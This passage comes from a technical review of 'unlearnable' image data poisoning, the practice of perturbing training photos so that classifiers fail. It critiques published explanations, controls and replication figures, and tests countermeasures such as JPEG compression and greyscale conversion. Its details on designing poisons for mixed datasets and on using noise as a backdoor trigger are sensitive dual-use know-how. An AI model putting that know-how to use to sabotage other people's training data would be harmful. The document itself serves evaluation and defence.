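| Its own class | 93.17% | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% |
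| The next class | 6.38% | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% |
| A random class | 14.88% | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

The middle row is the most informative. With matching noise, the picture and the noise both indicate the right class, so a network that had learned only from pictures could also score well. With the next class's noise, a network that used the picture would still often be right, but these networks almost never are. The last row adds little, because the randomly chosen class is the image's own a tenth of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For One-Pixel Shortcut, though, it implies an average accuracy of about 4% across all wrong classes, so the next class's noise happened to be unusually effective at lowering accuracy.

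An accuracy near zero still doesn't show that the network chose the class that belongs to the noise, because it could have chosen any wrong class. Liu and colleagues check this by randomly moving noise from one training image to another and counting an answer as correct if it matches the label that came with the noise. A network that ignored the noise would score about 10%.

Networks trained on autoregressive noise classified images by the transplanted noise 99.52% of the time. The rate was 96.60% for networks trained on PIL, about 94% for those trained on synthetic noise, and 88.96% for those trained on the kernel method's noise. Test images gave almost the same results, so the networks weren't relying on pictures they had memorized.

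Robust error-minimizing noise, a variant of error-minimizing noise that the poisoner computes with an adversarially trained surrogate, is an exception. A linear model fits this noise perfectly, and the network trained on it labels only 20.02% of the clean training images correctly. But when Liu and colleagues moved the noise to other images, the network predicted the class associated with the noise only 17.71% of the time. The swap test therefore doesn't support the simple shortcut that the linear fit would have suggested. Perhaps the noise works only in combination with the image for which the poisoner computed it.

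When the noise and the picture indicate different classes, a network that predicts the noise's class may still have learned something about the picture. In the ship-and-frog example, it could detect the ship and still output "frog" because the noise affects the output more than the picture does.

### Retrain the last layer

The last layer of an image network is a linear classifier. Everything before it is the feature extractor, which outputs 512 features in a ResNet-18. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues freeze the feature extractor of a poisoned network and replace the last layer with a new one fitted on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. If the new layer classifies clean test images well, the features must contain useful information.

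Even an untrained network has some useful features, because its random filters respond to edges and colours. The right comparison is therefore an untrained network given the same treatment. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a network for 60 passes through the poisoned data, save it after each pass, and report the best result.

| Training images | ResNet-18, original last layer | ResNet-18, new last layer | GoogLeNet, new last layer |
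|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 35.97% | 48.08% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 7.96% | 69.99% | 71.70% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% | 62.19% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% | 40.12% |
| Kernel method | 40.78% | 57.12% | 61.24% |
| Synthetic noise | 25.75% | 43.31% | 58.22% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% | 41.08% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | 36.32% |

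The original accuracy is a poor guide to what the network learned, because the adversarial poison has the lowest accuracy in that column but the best features. This fits the earlier finding that such noise contains features of the wrong class. A network that has learned to label cat features "airplane" has still learned cat features, and the new layer only has to correct the label.

For an owner, however, the 69.99% is ambiguous, because some of those cat features may have come from the noise, and so from the poisoner's surrogate, rather than from the protected photographs. The result with random noise is easier to interpret. Random noise contains no trace of any animal or vehicle, so whatever raised the result from 35.97% to 66.79% must have come from the photographs.

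Small gains in the table, such as the 3.59 points for sample-wise error-minimizing noise, could easily be luck, because choosing the best of 60 saved networks favours the poisoned ones. The gains also depend on the architecture. Training with autoregressive noise gave a ResNet-18 much better features than an untrained one, but it made a GoogLeNet's features worse. Five of the eleven datasets left GoogLeNet with worse features than it had before training. A vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches, gained at least 7 points on all eleven.

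The last-layer test is also a weaker guide to a trainer's prospects than it seems, because a trainer with 5,000 clean images could simply train on those. Liu and colleagues did so as a control and got 69% to 71% accuracy, about as much as the best ResNet-18 in the table. Training on the clean and poisoned images together shows whether the poisoned ones add anything. When they added 45,000 images with the adversarial poison to the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.08% to 80.40%. With error-minimizing noise, it rose from 69.36% to 70.37%. These are single runs, but like the last-layer test, they suggest that the adversarial poison leaves more for a network to learn.

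### When the network stops learning from the picture

With autoregressive and random noise, the network learned its best features early in training, and they then deteriorated. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the same sequence in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*. In their example, a ResNet-18's accuracy on training and test images rose together for about three passes through the training data, then training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy fell.

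Liu and colleagues compared the parameter gradient for a batch of perturbed images with the gradient for the same images without noise. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After one pass it was 1.00 for autoregressive noise and the adversarial poison, so the noise had made hardly any difference to what the network was learning. For error-minimizing noise it was already −0.12. After ten passes it was within 0.1 of zero for all eight methods. The early drop would explain why error-minimizing noise leaves such poor features, because the network has little time to learn from the images themselves.

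Networks trained on the adversarial poison don't follow this pattern to the end. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the features networks learned from this poison, and from the kernel method's, kept improving throughout training even though clean accuracy stayed low. Dang and colleagues' claim that networks learn only from the noise after the first few passes is therefore too general.

Dang and colleagues also asked which layers are responsible. They copied the first two blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on unlearnable images. In a second network, they copied and froze the last two blocks instead. The network with clean early layers did better on test images, and they conclude that noise in the early layers misleads the later ones. That seems plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The frozen early blocks still receive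 ordinary images, while the frozen late blocks receive features from new layers that may look nothing like the ones they were trained on.

### Does the noise make networks more linear?

Liu and colleagues have a broader theory that unlearnable data push a deep network towards behaving like a linear one, which is too simple to learn what a frog looks like. They test this with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, which relies on the network being roughly linear over the length of the step. They therefore treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

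The researchers trained ResNet-18s on mixtures of clean and perturbed images and compared each with a control trained on the clean part alone. With half the images perturbed by PIL, a step of 1/255 cut accuracy by 44.40 points, from 89.73% to 45.33%, while the control lost 28.00 points. At that mixture, all eight perturbation methods led to a larger loss than the control's, by between 9.60 points for self-ensemble protection and 25.44 for the adversarial poison. The effect was much less consistent with only a tenth of the images perturbed. At a step of 8/255, for example, the network trained with the adversarial poison lost 75.18 points, less than the 82.11 its control lost.

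So unlearnable data usually make networks easier to attack. Whether they make them more linear is a different question. For a small step of size $\epsilon$, the loss after the attack is about

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over the colour values. The increase depends on how *steep* the loss is, and a linear network can be steep or flat. Take two exactly linear classifiers that both give the correct class a lead of 1 point over its nearest rival. If the weights that determine this lead have absolute values adding up to 100, a step of 1/255 lowers it by 0.4 and the answer stands. If they add up to 1,000, the lead falls by 3.9 and the answer changes. The one-step attack beats only the second classifier, although neither is more linear than the other.

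Liu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that training on PIL made the class scores steeper, meaning more sensitive to small changes in a clean test image. They measured this with the singular values of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every score with respect to every colour value. Training on PIL raised the largest singular value from 69.03 to 72.76 and the smallest from 0.334 to 0.799. If the network were linear, the Jacobian would be the same for every image, but they don't report whether it is.

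Autoregressive noise is another problem for the theory. It is the one kind of noise that a linear model can't fit, yet it caused an extra loss of 25.15 points at 1/255, nearly the largest of all. The network trained on half PIL images was also more accurate on clean images than its control, at 89.73% against 87.69%. Liu and colleagues estimate that a linear classifier gets about 40% on CIFAR-10, so a network at nearly 90% can't have become very linear.

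A simpler reading is that a network trained on faint patterns learns to react to faint patterns, and the attack exploits this. To test linearity itself, one could take the class scores $f(x)$ and their Jacobian $J(x)$ and measure how far the slopes mispredict a real change:

$$\frac{\| f(x + \delta) - f(x) - J(x)\,\delta \|}{\| f(x + \delta) - f(x) \|}$$

This quantity is zero for an exactly linear network, however steep the network is. If it were consistently lower after training on unlearnable data than in the clean controls, that would support the theory. PIL works well whether or not the theory is true, since a poisoner can use a linear surrogate to plant a shortcut without making the network trained on the poisoned data linear.

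### Compare the features of clean and perturbed images

Zhu and colleagues propose yet another explanation, based on mutual information. The mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Zhu and colleagues apply it to the features that a trained network $g$ computes from clean images $X$ and from their perturbed versions $X'$:

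$$I\big(g(X), g(X')\big) = H\big(g(X')\big) - H\big(g(X') \mid g(X)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty about the perturbed features that remains when the clean ones are known. They claim that effective noise always lowers the mutual information between the two. The network then learns little from perturbed images of frogs that applies to clean ones.

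Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so they project the features onto single lines and estimate it from histograms of the projections.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Kernel method | 23.11% | 0.613 |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 0.587 |
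| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own method | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Across these kinds of noise and four more, the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information have a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend. Deeper networks lost more accuracy and more mutual information than shallow ones.

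Much of that correlation comes from the two extremes, harmless random noise and the method that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. Without them, it falls to 0.57 across eight methods, which is weak evidence for a general law. The relation isn't proportional either. Random noise lowers mutual information by 0.037 and barely affects accuracy. With error-minimizing noise, mutual information is only another 0.035 lower, but accuracy is 70 points lower.

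Changing the noise on purpose gives stronger evidence. When Zhu and colleagues modified the error-minimizing objective to also lower mutual information, accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own method pulls the perturbed features of each class close together. They justify this with a theorem: if the features of each class are nearly normally distributed, mutual information has an upper limit that falls as their spread shrinks. The theorem also treats the remaining-uncertainty term as a constant, which they defend by fixing the noise generator and the training method. But comparing kinds of noise means changing the generator, so the theorem can't explain the differences in the table.

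The loss of mutual information may be partly a symptom of the failure rather than a cause, because a network that labels perturbed images correctly and clean ones wrongly must compute different features for them. Low accuracy also doesn't require such a loss. A network that gave each class of clean images its own wrong label, calling every cat an airplane and every frog a cat, would score 0%, yet one could still infer the class of a perturbed image from the network's answer for the clean version. Mutual information is therefore a better measure of how uninformative a poisoned network's features are than of how often the network is wrong.

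### Which explanation fits which noise

The linear shortcut is a good explanation for synthetic noise and PIL. A linear model can classify the noise, and when the noise is moved to an image of another class, networks still predict the noise's class more than 90% of the time. The explanation also fits class-wise noise such as Regions-4, although when the patterns are purely random, a network learns a lot from the images before it relies on the noise. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise is probably the same kind of shortcut, but networks rely on it almost immediately.

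Autoregressive noise and CUDA also act as shortcuts, but not as additive linear ones. They rely on relations between neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks pick up easily. Zhu and colleagues found that autoregressive noise had no effect on fully connected networks with two or three layers. The kernel method's noise is a shortcut for a ResNet-18, whose predictions follow the noise when it is moved, but the network still learns useful features.

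Adversarial poison needs a different explanation. Its noise is linearly separable, but the network's accuracy is low largely because it learns real features and associates them with the wrong classes. Replacing the last layer therefore recovers much of the accuracy. None of these explanations is satisfactory for robust error-minimizing noise. A poisoner can test whether this noise works against ordinary training, but has little basis for predicting when it will stop working.

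## Measure the loss of accuracy

Experimenters report the results of both test-time attacks and availability attacks as the percentage of images the network labels correctly. Careless work makes this percentage too high for test-time attacks, where a weak attack makes the network look robust, and too low for availability attacks, where a weak training method makes the images look unlearnable.

### Robust accuracy and clean test accuracy

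To test a network against adversarial examples, the experimenter fixes its parameters $\theta$ and a budget $\epsilon$, then attacks each of the $m$ test images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly whatever the perturbation within the budget:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \, \#\big\{ i : f_\theta(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \big\}$$

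Here $f_\theta$ gives the network's label and # counts the images. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so the experimenter runs the best attacks available and counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. PGD fools it on 400 of those, and a different attack fools it on 30 of the remaining 550. Robust accuracy is then at most 52%, because further attacks could lower that figure but not raise it.

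A single run of PGD isn't enough, because it uses one starting point and one step size and can get stuck. AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one tries random changes without using gradients. Even AutoAttack can fail against an unusual defence. If a network rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. An adaptive attack, designed for the specific defence, could ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and restore it when checking the answer.

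For an availability attack, the experimenter perturbs the training set, trains new networks on it from random weights, and measures their accuracy on unaltered test images. A poisoner who calls a dataset $D'$ unlearnable is making a claim about the best result any trainer could get:

$$U(D') = \max_{T} \; \mathrm{Acc}\big(T(D')\big)$$

$T$ ranges over the training procedures open to the trainer, and Acc is clean test accuracy. Nobody can try every procedure either, but here each experiment gives a lower bound on $U$. If one network scores 15% and another scores 40%, then $U$ is at least 40%.

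Training the same model in the same way on clean data shows how accurate it would be without poisoning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that PIL left VGG-19 with 1.36% accuracy and DenseNet-121 with 3.14%. After clean training, VGG-19 reached 36.04% and DenseNet-121 reached 76.98%. The VGG-19 result is less impressive, even though its final accuracy is lower, because PIL reduced its accuracy by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 74 for DenseNet-121.

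### Controls for an availability attack

The test images have to come from outside the perturbed dataset. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained networks on five kinds of unlearnable data. All five networks labelled at least 99.98% of perturbed validation images correctly, but only 10% to 15% of clean ones.

The perturbation budgets must also match. The clearest example of why is CUDA, the blurring method, which became almost harmless once Liu and colleagues clipped its changes to 8/255. Clipping is a crude test, though, because a poisoner who knew of the cap would presumably have designed the filters to fit it.

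Two methods can also have different budgets when both look small. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, most methods could change every colour value by 8 levels out of 255, while synthetic and autoregressive noise had an $L_2$ limit of 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that limit allows a change of

$$\frac{255}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 4.6 \text{ levels per value}$$

So these two methods could change the image little more than half as much overall, although they could exceed 8 levels at individual points. The methods can be compared by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $20 \log_{10}(255/r)$ decibels, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change in brightness levels. Noise that uses the full 8 levels everywhere has a PSNR of 30.1. Liu and colleagues measured 30.2 for PIL, which therefore uses nearly its whole budget, and 18.8 for the original CUDA, or a typical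 change of about 29 levels.

Any noise added to the training images lowers accuracy somewhat, so a poison should be compared with random noise of the same size. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, random noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. TensorClog, an early poison meant to make gradients vanish, lowered it by about 10, so a good part of its effect may come from adding noise of any kind rather than from its method.

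The control should also have the same form as the poison, because random noise shared by a whole class is itself a strong poison. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiment with retrained last layers, such noise left a ResNet-18 with lower final accuracy than class-wise error-minimizing noise did, so the optimization gave no advantage by that measure.

The advantage of error-minimizing noise appears during training. Class-wise random noise takes about 15 passes through the data to work, and in tests by Huang and colleagues, a network trained with class-wise error-maximizing noise reached 50% accuracy at its best. Error-minimizing noise kept accuracy below 23%. An experimenter should therefore report both the best and the final accuracy of the run. The best figure applies to a trainer who has clean images and can use them to decide when to stop. Without clean images, the final figure applies,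 because accuracy on the perturbed images keeps rising and gives no sign of when to stop.

Testing one architecture isn't enough, especially at small perturbation budgets. With the untargeted adversarial poison at 8/255, the five networks that Fowl and colleagues trained had accuracies within 5 points of each other. At 4/255, MobileNetV2 scored 33.99% and VGG19 scored 52.97%. A poisoner who had tested only MobileNetV2 would have overrated the noise, since VGG19's accuracy was 19 points higher.

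Repeated runs matter because chance affects both the noise the poisoner computes and the training that follows. Fowl and colleagues give the ResNet-18's result as 6.25% with a spread of 0.17, but that small spread seems to come from retraining on one of their better sets of images. It is therefore a poor guide to how well the next set a poisoner computes will work.

### How well the published figures replicate

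Several groups have trained a ResNet-18 on the same kinds of perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The clean accuracies below come from results given earlier, collected here for comparison.

| Poison | Its makers | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6.25% or 7.25% | 7.96% | 11.21% | 19.11% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 19.93% | 24.56% | 24.17% | 24.82% |
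| Synthetic | 13.54% | 25.75% | – | 23.92% |
| Kernel method | – | 40.78% | 23.11% | 30.22% |

In the top three rows, every later figure is higher than the one first reported. For error-minimizing noise the gap is about 5 points each time, and an accuracy of 25% supports the same conclusion as 20%. Results for the adversarial poison vary more. In one replication it was nearly as strong as first reported, but in another the classifier's accuracy was almost three times the original figure, so it would be too simple to say that the effect has shrunk.

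The training settings differ, but not in a way that obviously explains the gap. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 passes, as Fowl and colleagues did, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 that fell along a cosine curve. Their clean baseline was 91.45%, about 3 points below the 94.56% in the original experiment. Weaker training should make a poison look stronger, but here the poison looks weaker. The random starting point of the noise may matter more. Training Fowl and colleagues' network on the newer images, and Liu and colleagues' network on the original ones, would show whether the accuracy depends on the images, and therefore the noise, or on how the network was trained.

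The kernel method has already had something close to such a test. Yuan and Wu distribute finished images, and Liu and colleagues used those rather than computing their own. If the other two groups did the same, the whole range from 23% to 41% comes from how the groups trained their classifiers. Either way, a 10-point difference between methods in two papers is poor evidence that one method is better.

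### When some of the images are clean

Most people who train classifiers collect images from many places, so some of their data will be clean. Huang and colleagues perturbed different shares of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise and trained a ResNet-18 on each mixture. For each mixture, they also trained a clean-only control on just the unperturbed images.

| Share perturbed | Mixture | Clean part only | Difference |
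|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | – |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% | +0.63 |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% | +0.54 |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% | +2.13 |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% | +2.55 |
| 100% | 19.93% | – | – |

In the column for mixtures, accuracy rises from 19.93% when every image is perturbed to 86.85% when a fifth of them are clean, but the control shows that the perturbed images still contribute little. The 10,000 clean images alone would have produced 84.30%, so the 40,000 perturbed ones added 2.55 points. Another 10,000 *clean* images would have added 5.47 points, as the row for 60% shows. By straight-line interpolation, the 40,000 perturbed images were equivalent to about 4,700 clean ones, and probably fewer, since the first extra images usually help most.

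This is a fairly good result for owners, who want the trainer to gain nothing from their photographs, because the trainer gained very little. The network still works, but that does not matter to them because other people's images made it work.

The same numbers are a failure if the goal is sabotage. Perturbing 80% of the data lowered the accuracy of the competitor's model by 8.1 points, from 94.95% to 86.85%. Deleting those images would have lowered it by 10.65 points. A saboteur who controls that much of a dataset does more harm by withholding the data than by poisoning it with this noise, and a competitor who finds 10,000 clean images avoids most of the damage.

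Poisoning can also do damage that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Huang and colleagues tested class-wise noise as a backdoor trigger by adding another class's noise to clean test images. With error-maximizing noise on only 20% of the training images, the network predicted the noise's class more than 75% of the time. Error-minimizing noise had to cover at least 80% of the training images to reach that rate. A saboteur could therefore benefit from a partly poisoned dataset even when accuracy on ordinary images looks normal.

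Fowl and colleagues ran the same comparison with their adversarial poison. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images perturbed, training on the mixture gave 88.23% accuracy, and training on the clean part alone gave 87.90%. With half the images perturbed, the mixture did worse than the clean part alone, at 92.20% against 92.48% on CIFAR-10 and 61.20% against 62.79% on ImageNet. In those two cases, a trainer who could recognize the poisoned images would have gained a little accuracy by discarding them. With 90% perturbed, including the poisoned images raised accuracy by 3.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.63 on ImageNet.

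Such small differences need a reliable control, but controls can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues trained a separate control, on clean images only, for each kind of noise they mixed in. The noise doesn't affect these controls, so at any given share of clean images their scores should differ only by chance. With half of CIFAR-10 clean, five such controls scored 87.69%, 88.59%, 88.12%, 87.99% and 81.87%. The 81.87% came from the control for robust error-minimizing noise, whose mixture scored 89.03%. The perturbed images therefore appear to add more than 7 points when the mixture is compared with its own control, but only about 1 when it is compared with the other four.

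All of an experiment's controls can also be too weak. Liu and colleagues' controls, trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, scored between 68.78% and 71.12%, while Fowl and colleagues' control, trained on the same number of images, scored 82.30%. The adversarial poison appeared to add 9 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 3 in Fowl and colleagues', and part of that difference is probably due to the weaker control. A control network should train until its accuracy on clean images stops rising.

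### Do perturbed images leave clean learning alone?

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why partial poisoning does so little. Let $\alpha$ be the share of perturbed images, $g_u$ the average gradient of their loss with respect to the network's parameters, and $g_c$ the average gradient for the clean images. A training step moves the parameters by $-\eta\,(\alpha g_u + (1-\alpha) g_c)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss $L_c$ on the clean training images therefore changes by

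$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta \, \big[ \alpha \, g_c \cdot g_u + (1-\alpha) \, \|g_c\|^2 \big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles throughout training, then $g_c \cdot g_u = 0$ and only $-\eta (1-\alpha) \|g_c\|^2$ remains. The network learns from the clean images as if the perturbed ones weren't there, but with a smaller learning rate.

The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumption. Liu and colleagues test it with the cosine similarities described earlier. After the first pass, while the network was still learning fast, the two gradients were nearly parallel for five of the eight kinds of noise. The similarities were close to zero for all eight only after ten passes.

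The test also used a different setting from the theorem's. Liu and colleagues trained the networks on fully perturbed data, but the theorem is about mixtures, and a network's weights will change differently if it is also trained on clean images. They compared each batch of perturbed images with the originals of the same images, although in a mixture the clean and perturbed images are different pictures. A better test would be to train on a mixture and record $g_c \cdot g_u / \|g_c\|^2$ at every pass. That ratio measures how much the perturbed images speed up or slow down learning from the clean ones, while a cosine doesn't account for the lengths of the gradients.

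Their results on mixtures suggest what happens when the assumption fails. The table below combines three of their measurements, ordered by accuracy when all images are perturbed.

| Noise | Clean accuracy, 100% perturbed | Clean accuracy, 90% perturbed | Cosine after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | 82.47% | 0.999 |
| PIL | 12.87% | 76.97% | 0.276 |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 79.55% | 1.000 |
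| Class-targeted adversarial | 19.11% | 80.40% | 0.999 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.24% | 74.86% | 0.869 |
| Synthetic | 23.92% | 74.30% | −0.090 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.82% | 70.37% | 0.000 |
| Kernel method | 30.22% | 71.49% | 0.425 |

Training on the clean tenth alone gives about 70% accuracy. Adding perturbed images raises this most, by 9 to 12 points, for the three kinds of noise with cosines of at least 0.999. Adding images with error-minimizing noise, which has a cosine of zero, makes almost no difference. Across all eight kinds, the rank correlation between the cosine and the mixture's accuracy is about 0.76. The argument therefore describes error-minimizing noise well, but for several other kinds, the perturbed images give useful gradients for a few passes, which improves the mixture's accuracy.

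Even with exact orthogonality, the theorem would not determine accuracy on new images, because $L_c$ is the loss on clean *training* images. A large network can bring that loss to zero by memorizing those images, but whether it labels new ones correctly depends on what else it has learned.

### A poison designed for mixtures

The formula also shows what a more ambitious saboteur would need. The loss on clean images rises during a step only if

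$$g_c \cdot g_u < -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \, \|g_c\|^2$$

If 80% of the images are perturbed and the gradients have equal length, a cosine below −0.25 is enough. If only 40% are perturbed, the cosine would have to be below −1.5, which is impossible, so the perturbed images would also have to produce the longer gradient.

In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) designed the Parameter Matching Attack for training sets that mix clean and poisoned images. They argue that the two levels of the usual objective conflict in this setting, because the trainer lowers the loss on clean images while the poisoner tries to raise it on clean images from the same source. Their poisoner instead tries to steer the trained network's parameters towards those of a network known to be bad.

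They train two surrogates side by side. One learns from the poisoner's perturbed images with correct labels, plus some clean images. The other, called the destination model, learns from the same clean images plus the poisoner's *originals* with random wrong labels. After each training step, they adjust the perturbations by signed gradient steps to reduce

$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

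The numerator is the distance between the two networks' parameters after step $t+1$. The denominator is how far the destination model's parameters have just moved, which keeps $d$ from shrinking as training slows down. The poisoner can use other images from the same source in place of the trainer's clean images.

With 80% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, the method reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 90.9% for a budget of 8/255, 78.0% for 16/255 and 60.2% for 25/255. The large budget is only part of the explanation, because Yu and Sakuma also gave six older methods 25/255, and models trained on those mixtures still scored between 86.4% and 93.8%. With 40% perturbed, the new method reduced accuracy to 72.0%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

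Yu and Sakuma compare all these figures with a single baseline of about 94%, from training on a fully clean dataset. They have no controls trained on each clean share alone, but controls in other papers give a rough idea. Training on only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues got 84.30% and Fowl and colleagues 87.90%. The 60.2% accuracy at 25/255 is far below both, so the perturbed images almost certainly do harm at that budget. At 16/255 the harm is smaller and less certain. At 8/255, the usual budget, the mixture beats both controls, so the perturbed images may well have helped the trainer.

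This counts against any general claim that perturbed images neither help nor hinder, at least for a poisoner willing to make visible changes. A budget of 25/255 is almost a tenth of the brightness range. Noise that used all of it would give a PSNR of 20 decibels, close to the 18.8 of the original CUDA. That much distortion might not matter to a saboteur, but few people would want it in their portraits.

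### Measuring protection for one person

When someone perturbs only their own few photographs, those photographs are always mixed with a much larger number of clean ones in the training set. In the WebFace test described earlier, the network still recognized the 50 protected people in 16% of clean photographs. The clean-only control here is practically 0%, because a network trained without a person's photographs could not learn to match that person's face to their name. All of the 16% therefore comes from training on the perturbed photographs. Random guessing among all 10,575 people in the training set would give about 0.01%.

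Whether 16% accuracy is low enough depends on how the correct identifications are distributed among the 50 people, which the average doesn't show. If the system had an independent 16% chance of recognizing each photograph of a protected person, it would recognize at least one of ten photographs with probability $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or 83%. If it instead always recognized 8 of the 50 people and never the other 42, most users would have full protection and a few would have none. An evaluation meant for individuals should report accuracy for each person. It should also report accuracy for the same 50 people after clean training, since the 86% that Huang and colleagues report for comparison comes from other people's faces.

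Face verification needs a different measure because it doesn't choose a name from a list. Huang and colleagues tested it on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice, and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. The AUC fell to 0.53, but only when they perturbed the whole collection.

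The clean-only control shows why better noise on the 50 people's photographs would not have prevented verification. The network would very probably have learned to compare faces just as well without those photographs. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people's faces, about a quarter of the number in WebFace, were enough to train a good feature extractor. A person whose images have been made useless for training can therefore still be recognized by a system trained on other people's images.

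### What counts as unlearnable

Liu and colleagues group earlier work by its goal for clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and some others aim for accuracy close to random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Yuan and Wu aim for the lowest accuracy possible. A result of 3% is better than 10% under the second goal but worse under the first, because a network can score far below chance only if it has learned to tell the classes apart and then mislabels them.

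Liu and colleagues prefer random guessing as the criterion because a model should extract nothing useful from protected data, but chance accuracy doesn't prove that the model has extracted nothing. Class-wise random noise is close to perfect by this criterion, yet retraining the last layer showed that the network had learned a great deal from the pictures.

The other half of Liu and colleagues' definition is better. It says that a network trained on 30% clean images and 70% protected ones should do as well as one trained on the clean 30% alone. This measures directly what the protected images contributed, and it can rank methods very differently from the usual measure. In the table of eight kinds of noise above, the rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is −0.88. Self-ensemble protection leaves the lowest accuracy when every image carries noise, but its images are also the most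 useful to a trainer who has a few clean ones. Error-minimizing noise is second to last by the usual measure but protects best in the mixture. These are single runs, but accuracy varies by 12 points across the mixtures, while the controls for the 30% clean share stayed within 2.4 points of each other.

The right measure of accuracy loss depends on the poisoner's purpose. A saboteur who can perturb a competitor's entire dataset wants the model's accuracy on clean test images to be as low as possible. An owner whose images will be mixed with many clean ones should compare the accuracy of a model trained on the mixture with that of a model trained on only the clean images. Most published rankings of availability attacks will mislead this owner.

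Shared benchmarks can at least remove the differences in training. APBench, released in 2023, runs many availability attacks and countermeasures in one code base. Using it still leaves open which quantity to measure, and classification accuracy may be too narrow. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tested unlearnable images on several tasks and found that networks could still use them to learn semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. An owner who wants photographs to be useless for training in general would have to test the other tasks a trainer might care about, because low classification accuracy is evidence about only one.

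## Test whether a trainer can learn from the images anyway

A trainer can use procedures other than ordinary training. Some need only the images, while the rest need clean images, a network that someone else has trained, or much more computation.

### Greyscale and JPEG

The countermeasures that need the least computation alter the images before training. Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with a single brightness, 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Noise that raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 changes this brightness by only 0.04 levels, which disappears in rounding.

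JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A lower quality setting rounds more coarsely. Zhuoran Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed compression as a countermeasure in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023). In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested compression and channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue values at random, on eight kinds of noise. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

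| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | Channel shuffle | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45% | 88.84% | 91.99% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.82% | 89.15% | 57.64% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| Synthetic noise | 23.92% | 82.79% | 73.04% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Kernel method | 30.22% | 70.55% | 56.21% | 63.48% | 74.64% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 23.24% | 69.35% | 64.37% | 82.85% | 82.79% |
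| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 38.38% | 14.25% | 86.53% | 83.35% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 19.11% | 19.38% | 13.56% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 17.01% | 10.88% | 50.87% | 76.71% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | 9.61% | 9.80% | 83.08% | 82.43% |

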